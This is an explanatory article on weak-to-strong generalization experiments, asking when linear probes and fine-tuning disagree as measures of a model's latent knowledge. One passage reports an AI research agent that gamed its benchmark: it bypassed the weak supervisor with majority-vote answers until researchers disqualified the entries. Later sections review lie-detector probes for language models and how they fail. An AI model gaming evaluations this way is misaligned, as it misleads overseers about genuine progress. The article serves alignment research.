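# When linear probes and fine-tuning disagree in weak-to-strong experiments

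## The weak-to-strong experiment, fine-tuning and linear probes

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large, capable model on labels from a smaller, less accurate one. Some of those labels are wrong, so the large model may learn to reproduce the mistakes, or it may become more accurate than the smaller model. OpenAI introduced the experiment in December 2023, and other groups have since run it on openly available models.

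Interpreting the result requires some idea of how much information about the task the large model contained before the experiment. Researchers commonly estimate this by fitting a linear classifier (a linear probe) to the unchanged model's activations, or by fine-tuning the whole model on the task and measuring its performance. The two estimates often differ.

### Why anyone trains a strong model on weak labels

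Developers steer today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The founding study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls such raters "weak supervisors".

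In 2023 nobody could directly study humans supervising superhuman models, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same motivation, but treats the problem as more immediate because models already write vast amounts of code.

The large model (the student) might not beat its supervisor. Training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, and with unlimited data a perfect match would leave it exactly as accurate as the supervisor. In this outcome, called imitation, the student reproduces the supervisor's errors along with its correct labels. The student could do better if pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, has already given it a good grasp of the task. The weak labels then only have to indicate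 which task is wanted. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning training or prompting that brings out knowledge the model already has. They call that knowledge latent if the model does not show it in its outputs by default.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several other ways a student can beat its supervisor, drawn from the theoretical literature. The student may have greater capacity or stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple), or its training may stop before it has learned the supervisor's errors. The paper then studies a case in linear regression where teacher and student have the same capacity and training rule. The student sees only a limited number of labelled inputs, which confines its solution to a smaller space and prevents it from copying the teacher exactly. If something like this also happens in language models,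 a gain over the supervisor does not by itself prove latent knowledge, and an independent estimate of what the student knew becomes more valuable.

### The design, step by step

Burns and colleagues used base models (models that have only been pretrained) from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

1. Split the training data in half, keeping related items (such as two questions about one passage) together. Fine-tune a small model on the first half using ground truth, the labels that count as correct. This model is the weak supervisor.
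2. Have the supervisor predict the answers for the second half, which it has not seen. Its predictions are the weak labels. They are probabilities, so an item might carry the label "80% yes".
3. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then test all three models on the same questions and score them against ground truth. During step 3, they decide when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels. Stopping when accuracy on ground truth is highest would be cheating, because a supervisor of a superhuman model would have no ground truth to check against.

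Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as intuitively corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". This is an interpretation, and the rest of the discussion depends on it. Step 4 itself measures how well the large model does after training on correct answers.

The usual summary of such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

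A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor.

The same study included an image experiment in which the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, so its PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. A second, stronger student with the same supervisor reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, giving a PGR of 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. The second student gained more over AlexNet but has the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

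The PGR is also sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling accuracies are close. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeats the design with two open Qwen models, of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters, and finds a gap of roughly ten points of accuracy between supervisor and ceiling. With that gap, one point of student accuracy changes the PGR by about 0.1.

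A high PGR also doesn't show where the accuracy came from. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods, again on Qwen models. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods. On math problems, however, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and it skipped the weak teacher altogether. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, whose scores would otherwise have looked like successful elicitation.

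### What a probe reads and what fine-tuning changes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses them to compute an update and adds it to them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express a token's vector after any layer as its initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

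These vectors are the model's activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they change only in training. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The "final-layer activations", written h, are the vector just before that step.

A linear probe is a classifier of the form

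score = w · h + b

where w is a list of numbers as long as h and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. For a yes/no question, a positive score means yes. If h had only two entries, (2, −1), and the probe had w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3, the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer would be yes. Real activations have far more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. To fit the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record h for each, and choose the w and b whose scores agree best with the labels. With the usual method, logistic regression, the function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of yes. The model's own weights stay fixed, or "frozen", throughout.

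Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to see what each layer of a network contributes. In the networks they examined, linear classifiers separated the classes better at deeper layers. Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer when they compared probing with fine-tuning, so their probes would miss information that a linear classifier could read only from a middle layer.

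Linear probes are attractive because they can do so little by themselves. *How to Probe* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, argues that a linear probe has so little modelling capacity that its results must reflect the "knowledge" of the frozen network underneath. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, saying that high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Here, a task is linearly readable if a linear classifier can predict the answers from the activations on examples it wasn't trained on.

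Fine-tuning continues training the model itself. For the yes/no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the unembedding with a small linear layer with two outputs, one for no and one for yes. They initialized this layer with the old unembedding weights for the tokens "0" and "1", then trained it together with the layers beneath it.

A fine-tuned classifier also ends with a linear score, since its "yes" output minus its "no" output has the form w · h + b, as in a probe. Fitting a probe adjusts only w and b and keeps the activations h as pretraining left them, while fine-tuning can also change h. Fine-tuning could in principle reach any classifier that a probe can by leaving the lower layers unchanged, so when a probe is more accurate, the cause must lie in the training (its labels, its amount of data or the path it took).

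Probes also take much less compute than fine-tuning. In experiments where both supervisor and student were probes, Burns and colleagues made up to 200 passes over the data, compared with two for fine-tuning on the language tasks, and still found the probes faster and easier to run. They used probes to try out ideas quickly, and they write that fine-tuning gave better results but the trends looked similar. The two students in the image example above were linear probes on frozen networks that had learned from images without labels.

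Varying the method and the labels gives the five measurements that the founding study compares on a subset of its language tasks.

| Measurement | Labels for updating the strong model's weights | Labels for fitting the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-label probe, lp(weak) | none | weak labels |
| Ground-truth probe, lp(gt) | none | ground truth |
| Weak-label fine-tuning, ft(weak) | weak labels | no probe |
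| Probe after fine-tuning, ft(weak) + lp(gt) | weak labels | ground truth |
| Ground-truth fine-tuning, ft(gt) | ground truth | no probe |

Weak-label fine-tuning is the student of step 3, and ground-truth fine-tuning is the ceiling of step 4. The probe after fine-tuning uses activations that training on weak labels has already altered, so it describes the student rather than the pretrained model. Only lp(weak) and lp(gt) use the pretrained model's original activations.

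### The three families of tasks

The language tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes/no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer is correct. They also balanced the test sets between yes and no, so that guessing scores 50%.

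In the chess task, the model receives the moves of a game as text, up to a puzzle position from lichess.org, and has to write the best next move. The supervisor trains on 50,000 puzzles, then labels another 50,000 for the student with the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Because the model generates a move as text instead of predicting yes or no, the two-way probe described above would need some redesign to work here.

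The third task is reward modelling, a component of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each item has a conversation, two chatbot replies, and a label showing which reply a human rater preferred. The model gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that the rater preferred the second. The data belong to OpenAI and are not public. A linear probe would be easy to define for this task because the score is already a linear function of the final activations.

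The founding study reports probe results for language classification and images, but not for chess or reward modelling. The omission matters because weak-label fine-tuning gave very different results across task families. PGR was often above 50% for the largest students on the language tasks, but only around 10% in reward modelling and close to zero in chess with the smallest supervisors.

### When the two estimates disagree

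On the language tasks, the ground-truth probe averaged 72% and ground-truth fine-tuning averaged 82%. The ten-point gap could mean that fine-tuning added new knowledge to the model, or that the model already contained this knowledge in a form that no linear classifier could read from its last layer.

The opposite result, in which a probe on the original model outperforms the same model fine-tuned on weak labels, is just as hard to interpret. It suggests that the activations held information missing from the student's answers. But if the probe was trained on ground-truth labels, its advantage may come from having more accurate labels than the student. It is therefore unclear which result is the better measure of the information in the original model.

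## What each measurement can be compared with

The averages of 72% and 82% come from an experiment in which Burns and colleagues applied all five measurements to the same subset of their language tasks.

| Measurement | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak-label probe, lp(weak) | no number in the text, below 72% |
| Ground-truth probe, lp(gt) | 72% |
| Weak-label fine-tuning, ft(weak) | no number in the text, below 78% |
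| Probe after fine-tuning, ft(weak) + lp(gt) | 78% |
| Ground-truth fine-tuning, ft(gt) | 82% |

The two weak-label results appear only as bars in a chart. The upper limits in the table follow from remarks in the text: probing and fine-tuning both did worse with weak labels than with ground truth, and the probe after fine-tuning clearly beat weak-label fine-tuning. These remarks don't show whether the fine-tuned student beat the ground-truth probe.

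The account of the experiment also leaves out which datasets went into the average, how large the supervisor and student were, and how many ground-truth labels the probes were trained on. The models date from 2023, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. An average gap of ten points could mean ten points on every task, or forty points on a quarter of the tasks and none on the rest. Burns and colleagues conclude that, for most tasks, the strong model's final activations do not represent the best solution completely linearly, which would rule out the second pattern. Readers can check this roughly because the appendices plot ground-truth accuracy by dataset for both probes and fine-tuned models, using matching code numbers instead of dataset names.

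Burns and colleagues describe the 78% as closing 60% of the gap between the ground-truth probe and ground-truth fine-tuning, since (78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6. A PGR uses the weak supervisor's accuracy as its baseline, but this calculation uses the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels, so the 60% is not a PGR. No one could obtain the 78% in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate, because fitting the last probe requires ground truth.

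### Changing one thing at a time

The difference between any two of the five accuracies is easy to interpret only if the two methods differ in a single respect.

| Difference | What changes | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| lp(gt) − lp(weak) | label quality, with the model's weights fixed | positive, no number |
| ft(gt) − ft(weak) | label quality, with the weights free to change | more than 4 points |
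| ft(gt) − lp(gt) | freedom to change the weights, with ground truth | 10 points |
| ft(weak) − lp(weak) | freedom to change the weights, with weak labels | no number |
| ft(weak) + lp(gt), minus lp(gt) | whether the model trained on weak labels before probing | 6 points |
| ft(weak) + lp(gt), minus ft(weak) | labels for the last linear layer | positive, no number |
| lp(gt) − ft(weak) | label quality and freedom to change the weights | no number |

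When both methods were trained on ground truth, fine-tuning scored ten points higher than linear probing on average. Probes and fine-tuned models also differ in how long they train and how fast they learn, so changing the weights may not account for the whole gap.

The student can be compared with a probe trained on its own activations. The student ends in a linear layer, so both classifiers draw a linear boundary through the same activations, but they use different labels to place it. The probe was more accurate, so the activations must have allowed a better boundary than the one the student found by training on weak labels. This comparison doesn't show whether that training brought out old knowledge or added new knowledge.

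The last row of the table is what people often have in mind when they compare "the probe" with "fine-tuning", and it changes two things at once. Adding and subtracting lp(weak) separates them:

lp(gt) − ft(weak) = [lp(gt) − lp(weak)] − [ft(weak) − lp(weak)]

The first bracket is the benefit of better labels to a probe, and the second is the benefit of changing the weights when the labels are weak. The ground-truth probe scores higher if the first benefit is larger. Which benefit is larger depends partly on the supervisor.

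Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground-truth probe reaches 72%. With a poor supervisor, the weak-label probe reaches 65% and the fine-tuned student 70%. Compared with the weak-label probe, using ground-truth labels adds 7 points and changing the weights adds 5, so the ground-truth probe leads the student by 2. With a better supervisor, the weak-label probe reaches 70% and the student 76%. Ground-truth labels now add only 2 points and changing the weights adds 6, so the ground-truth probe trails by 4. The pretrained strong model and the information in its activations are the same in both cases, so a reader who took the sign of the difference as a fact about that model would draw opposite conclusions from the two experiments.

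Short summaries of the 2023 study tend to omit these distinctions. *The weak to strong generalization (WTSG) paper in 60 seconds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that linear probing and prompting both "seem to work about as well" as fine-tuning. That is a fair description of the trends but wrong about accuracy, at least for probes, which scored ten points lower than fine-tuning when both were trained on ground-truth labels. Prompting with five worked examples became competitive with fine-tuning only in the largest models.

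*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models fine-tuning as learning a new linear function on top of fixed representations, which is the same as training a linear probe if those representations are a model's activations. One reason the paper gives for this simplification is that fine-tuning a language model often changes the weights so little that its outputs respond almost linearly to the change. The linear description may then be accurate, but its inputs are gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each weight, rather than the final-layer activations that a probe uses. Fine-tuning could be linear in this sense and still beat a linear probe by ten points, so the theory doesn't make the two measurements interchangeable.

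### Experiments that use only probes

Using probes for every measurement, including the ceiling, avoids mixing methods. In the probe-only language experiments of Burns and colleagues, the ceiling was a second probe on the large model, trained on ground-truth labels.

Because the trends with probes resembled those from fine-tuning, probe experiments could suggest methods to try with fine-tuning. The confidence loss and bootstrapping both showed promise with probes before they improved the fine-tuned students. The confidence loss adds a training term that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. Simpler terms that push every prediction away from 50% also helped in early probe experiments, but they generally did less well than the confidence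 loss with fine-tuning, so a method that works with probes still needs to be tested with fine-tuning.

The two students that learned from AlexNet's labels were also probes, one on a ResNet-50 and the other on a larger ViT-B/8. Both networks were trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. Burns and colleagues fitted the probes to 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on another 10,000.

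The DINO test addresses a weakness in the language experiments. A language model's pretraining text probably contains many questions like those in the test sets, along with human answers, which may make the relevant knowledge unusually easy to bring out. The DINO networks were trained without classification labels, so whatever they had learned about the categories was latent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on weak labels can bring out latent knowledge, but it doesn't show whether probes do this better than fine-tuning, because nobody fine-tuned the DINO networks for comparison. The floor also differs in kind from the other measurements, since AlexNet is a complete trained network rather than a probe.

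The ResNet-50 student has the higher PGR in this experiment, 58%, but it is less accurate than the ViT-B/8 student and has a lower ceiling. Using the ViT-B/8 ceiling of 74.9% for both students lowers the ResNet-50 student's PGR to 4.1 / 18.3, or about 22%. The ViT-B/8 student's PGR stays at 42%, so the ranking reverses.

### How the floor and the ceiling change the PGR

The same thing can happen when one student is a probe and the other is a fine-tuned model. The following numbers are invented.

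| | Supervisor (floor) | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes throughout | 62% | 69% | 72% | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| Fine-tuning throughout | 66% | 74% | 82% | 8 / 16 = 50% |

The fine-tuned student is five points more accurate than the probe, even though PGR makes the probe look like the better way to use weak labels. The probe's PGR is high mainly because a probe on this model cannot do much better than 72% even with correct labels, so there was little to recover.

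On the fine-tuning scale, the probe student scores (69 − 66) / (82 − 66) = 3 / 16, or about 19%, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned student. The fine-tuned student scores (74 − 62) / (72 − 62) = 120% on the probe scale. Both scales are valid, but they measure different things. The 70% is the share of a probe's possible improvement that remains when it is trained on weak labels, and the 19% is how far the probe student gets towards the best result obtained from the model. The second is usually more relevant for estimating the knowledge already in the model, though a fine-tuning ceiling may include knowledge gained during fine-tuning.

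A small rearrangement of the formula makes the role of the floor easier to see:

PGR = 1 − (ceiling − student) / (ceiling − floor)

PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling that the student closes. If the student's accuracy stays fixed below the ceiling, a better supervisor lowers PGR, because the student's shortfall stays the same while the gap shrinks. With a student at 74% and a ceiling at 82%, PGR is 60% for a supervisor at 62%, 50% for one at 66%, and 33% for one at 70%. In a real experiment, a better supervisor also gives the student better labels, which tends to raise the student's accuracy and therefore PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compares students trained by several weak models and concludes that the variation in PGR between those supervisors offers no meaningful insight.

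A student can exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling is the result of one particular way of training on ground truth. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives an example from math problems, where the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training reached 16.8%, a PGR of 66%. The first stage of the paper's own method reached 21.2%, a PGR of 9.8 / 8.2, or about 120%. Ground-truth training probably failed to bring out some of what the strong model could do.

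The PGR is meaningless when the supervisor is more accurate than the ceiling. With a supervisor at 90%, a ceiling at 89% and a student at 88%, the formula gives (−2) / (−1), or 200%, even though the student is the least accurate of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the entry blank.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) supplements the PGR with an outperforming ratio, which doesn't need a ceiling. It is the excess risk (error beyond the lowest achievable) of a strong model trained directly on the limited correct labels available, divided by the excess risk of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio above 1 means that the student did better. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model on the correct labels would have used fewer resources and been more accurate.

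Anyone with enough correct labels to fit a ground-truth probe could also fine-tune on them, so a ground-truth probe that beats a weak-label student does not show that probing is the better method. To show that, the probe would have to beat fine-tuning on the same correct labels, and in the 2023 results it did not on average. The result might be different with only a handful of labels, but the published averages are not broken down by number of labels.

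### Repeats on newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the full five-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. A few groups have covered parts of it, mostly on older models.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, ran the experiment with the most similar methods. Its interpretability team used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion, both released in 2024. The team trained probes on the supervisor's predictions for the student's training set and evaluated them on the student's test set. This is the ft(weak) − lp(weak) comparison for which the 2023 text gives no number. The team excluded four of the 25 datasets, those on which all models were nearly perfect.

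On the remaining 21, the probes mostly did worse than the fine-tuned student, with some extremely low PGRs, though they occasionally did better. The team tried a linear probe and a k-nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies an item by the labels of the 50 training items with the most similar activations. Changing the layer or the regularisation strength didn't make either probe obviously better.

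Three details limit the comparison with Burns and colleagues. The EleutherAI probes read layer 16 of 32 instead of the last layer. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which allows only low-rank changes to the weights and so constrains the student more than full fine-tuning does. The team scored everything by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item receives a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. The fine-tuned students also trained with a confidence loss by default, while the linear probes were ordinary logistic regressions, so some of the student's lead could come from the loss. The team found only weak evidence that this loss helps at such model sizes, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The post reports neither a ground-truth probe nor a probe after fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much correct labels would have helped.

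The preprint *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also measures the effect of weak-label training on later probes. It compares probe performance on several language concepts before and after weak-to-strong training, and reports that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the ground-truth concepts easier to separate linearly. This is the same direction as the 2023 result, a rise from 72% to 78%.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent experiment. It uses human-preference data to test two open models from 2023 and 2024 at many points during pretraining, with 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The paper describes its students as fine-tuned on weak labels, but reports their accuracy with a linear head on a frozen network. If the network stayed frozen throughout, these students are weak-label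 probes in the sense of lp(weak), and their ceilings are ground-truth probes. In that case, the experiment provides a lot of evidence about how label quality affects a linear readout, but very little about what changes when the network's weights are also trained.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

A comparison between probing and fine-tuning is much easier to interpret if it meets these conditions:

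1. Both methods train on the same examples with the same labels. Equally accurate labels are not enough. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with identical error rates, placing the errors at random in one set and on the longest items in another, and the students' results varied widely.
2. Both methods face the same test set and the same metric. A classifier that ranks every item correctly but has its cutoff in the wrong place can have a perfect ROC AUC and an accuracy of 50%.
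3. Every PGR uses the same floor and ceiling, and the raw accuracies appear next to it. When a researcher wants to test an extra training step, the ceiling model should get that step too. Burns and colleagues did this when they gave their reward-model students additional training on unlabelled conversations.
4. The report names the layer that the probe reads and explains how the researchers chose it. Trying all the layers and keeping the one with the best test accuracy gives the probe an advantage that fine-tuning didn't have.
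5. The report states when training stopped and which labels decided this. On the language tasks in 2023, stopping fine-tuning at the best point according to ground truth raised the PGR by about 10 percentage points over stopping according to weak labels, and by about 15 over training to the end. A probe with access to ground truth for this decision could beat a fine-tuned student without it, even if both trained on identical weak labels.

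## Does a successful probe show that the model knows the answer?

Even a comparison that meets all these conditions yields only accuracies. Getting from the accuracy of a ground-truth probe to a claim about what the strong model knew takes a further argument, which researchers often leave out. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to a model's outputs, fits a probe to every layer and keeps the best one. It then treats the average score that this probe gives to correct answers as a measure of the knowledge retained inside the model. Written out, the argument behind such a measure has four steps:

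1. The probe predicts ground truth on examples outside its training set.
2. The probe is too simple to have learned the task by itself.
3. So the model's activations encode the answer.
4. What a model encodes in this way, it knows.

Step 1 is a measurement. Steps 2 and 4 are assumptions, and step 3 is only as clear as the word "encode".

### Is the probe too simple to have learned the task?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from them. The classifier would then be solving the task itself, and its accuracy would show nothing about the underlying model.

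Linear probes are much weaker, but they can still memorise. If h has d entries, then for any yes/no labelling of d + 1 examples, some w and b fit it perfectly, barring coincidences such as three examples on one line. Activation vectors in models with seven or eight billion parameters often have 4,096 entries. A probe could therefore fit 4,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels were random, so its training accuracy would be no evidence that the model knows the answer. Its test accuracy would still be evidence, but with so few examples per entry, it depends heavily on regularisation, and a low score may be due to too few labels rather than missing information in the activations.

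Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation with what they call control tasks. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same in all sentences. Nothing about language explains these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, they obtained these results:

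| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task. But the large neural network also learned 93% of the arbitrary tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real task may come from memorisation. The linear probe memorised less, though 71% is still a lot for a supposedly simple classifier. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in tagging, which suggests the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one.

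Most weak-to-strong tasks need a different control, because whole questions don't recur the way words do. If every question gets its own random label, the training questions carry no information about the test questions, and any probe will score about 50%. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which studies how reasoning models judge arguments, ran this check and found chance accuracy. The check can catch leaks between the training and test sets, but detecting a shortcut requires assigning the random labels by a feature that recurs across questions, such as topic or length.

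*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, so they must have used information besides position. Their average lead in AUC was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

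Control tasks assume that the activations lack whatever the task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels don't guarantee this. Activations contain the identity of each word, which is all a probe needs to learn a random table from words to tags. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This weakens the case against probes with low selectivity, so Barez and colleagues treat a low value as inconclusive. High selectivity still counts in a probe's favour, but it is evidence only against the particular shortcut that the control task imitates.

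Another way to test step 2 is to fit the same probe to a representation that should contain less relevant information. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a context layer with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, nearly as many as on the two trained layers (97.2% and 96.6%). So 97% accuracy on this task shows very little about what the trained layers learned from context.

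The baseline can also score much lower than the probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument absent from the probe's training data. A baseline using only word overlap reached 0.759 and one using a separate text encoder reached 0.642, so it is hard to credit the probe alone for the result.

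In a weak-to-strong experiment, the small supervisor model provides a baseline for probes on the large model. Suppose a probe on the small model's activations scores 70% and the same probe on the large model's activations scores 72%. The second probe is successful by ordinary standards, but at most two points of its accuracy can reflect information that is easier to read in the larger model. If the small model's probe scored 55%, the same 72% would be much better evidence.

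### What it means to encode an answer

Classical information theory measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with this measure using intercepted encrypted messages. By this measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

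By this standard, almost any activations encode the answer. The text of a logic puzzle determines its solution before a model processes it, and activations computed from the text cannot contain more information about the solution than the text does. Step 3 therefore needs a narrower meaning.

Xu and colleagues provide one by fixing a family V of classifiers that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given X, is

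H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ p that any classifier in V can achieve

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If yes and no are equally common, the uncertainty without X is 1 bit. Suppose the best linear classifier is right 72% of the time and always 72% confident. The remaining uncertainty is −0.72 log₂ 0.72 − 0.28 log₂ 0.28, or about 0.86 bits, so the usable information is about 0.14 bits. A classifier that is right 82% of the time, with matching confidence, extracts about 0.32 bits, more than twice as much.

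With V limited to linear classifiers, step 3 becomes the claim that the activations contain linearly usable information about the answer. A probe estimates this information, with some sampling error. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this error for simple linear predictors. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labeled examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

Computation can also increase usable information, unlike information in the classical sense. Decrypting a message adds no content but makes the message readable. Similarly, a network's layers can rearrange the information in an input so that a classifier can use it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the converse case, in which a representation has high total information about a label but little linearly usable information, because it encodes the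 label in a highly non-linear form.

Linear classifiers are a reasonable convention for probes because neurons in a network begin by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, so the next layer could pick up linearly usable information directly. But a slightly richer family of classifiers would give a different result on the same model, and a model with no linearly usable information about the answer may still hold that information in another form.

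### The answer, or something that goes with it

A probe can also be selective and accurate while detecting the wrong feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30b. These probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data, but 37% to 41%, well below chance, on negated versions of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

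A probe would behave like this if it had learned to detect words that belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" also belong together in the false sentence. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied data would probably produce better probes. Their deeper worry is that training labels have to come from settled claims, whose truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

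More recent experiments have found the same weakness in other settings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

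The result in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* is more troubling for the idea that models have latent knowledge. Probes trained on arguments that Qwen models had judged correctly predicted validity well on other arguments the models had judged correctly. On arguments that had fooled the models, the probes performed at or below chance. The model's verdict matched the truth in every training case, so the probes may have learned to detect the verdict instead of validity. If so, they give no access to knowledge beyond what the model already states.

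A better test set can address much of this objection. Villuri and colleagues made each false conclusion by changing one detail of a true one. Some use the same words in a different order. For example, if the true conclusion is that the application builds and CI (a testing system) marks the module as tested, the false one swaps "application" and "module". The probe still reached an AUC of about 0.90 when the true and false conclusions shared the same words, so it can't have relied only on which words appear.

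### Encoding and use

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a linear probe to the final layer on trials where the model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. The probe picked the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The paper describes such information as "present but not used".

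A probe can succeed at the final layer by reading information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Let h be the final-layer activation, w the probe's direction, and u the unembedding weights for "yes" minus those for "no". The model scores "yes" above "no" when the margin u · h is positive. Adding αw to h changes this margin by α(u · w). If u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the change is zero for any α. The second entry of h could then separate true from false perfectly without affecting the model's answer.

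There is no such shortcut for earlier layers, so researchers have to edit the activations and test the effect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe an experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The model has to say whether a statement, such as "Paris is in France", is true. The experimenters shift its activations along the direction that supposedly represents truth, then check whether its probabilities for "True" and "False" move accordingly. If performance systematically gets worse, the model was probably using that direction. But a large enough edit can harm a model for unrelated reasons, so a shift of equal size in a random direction is a sensible control.

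Elicitation is supposed to bring out information that the model has but doesn't use, so a failed test of use is no reason to expect fine-tuning to fail. Someone interested in elicitation may therefore fairly reply that none of this matters much. But accepting this reply means giving up the plain reading of step 4. The probe has found information that training might connect to the output, and calling it knowledge requires more evidence.

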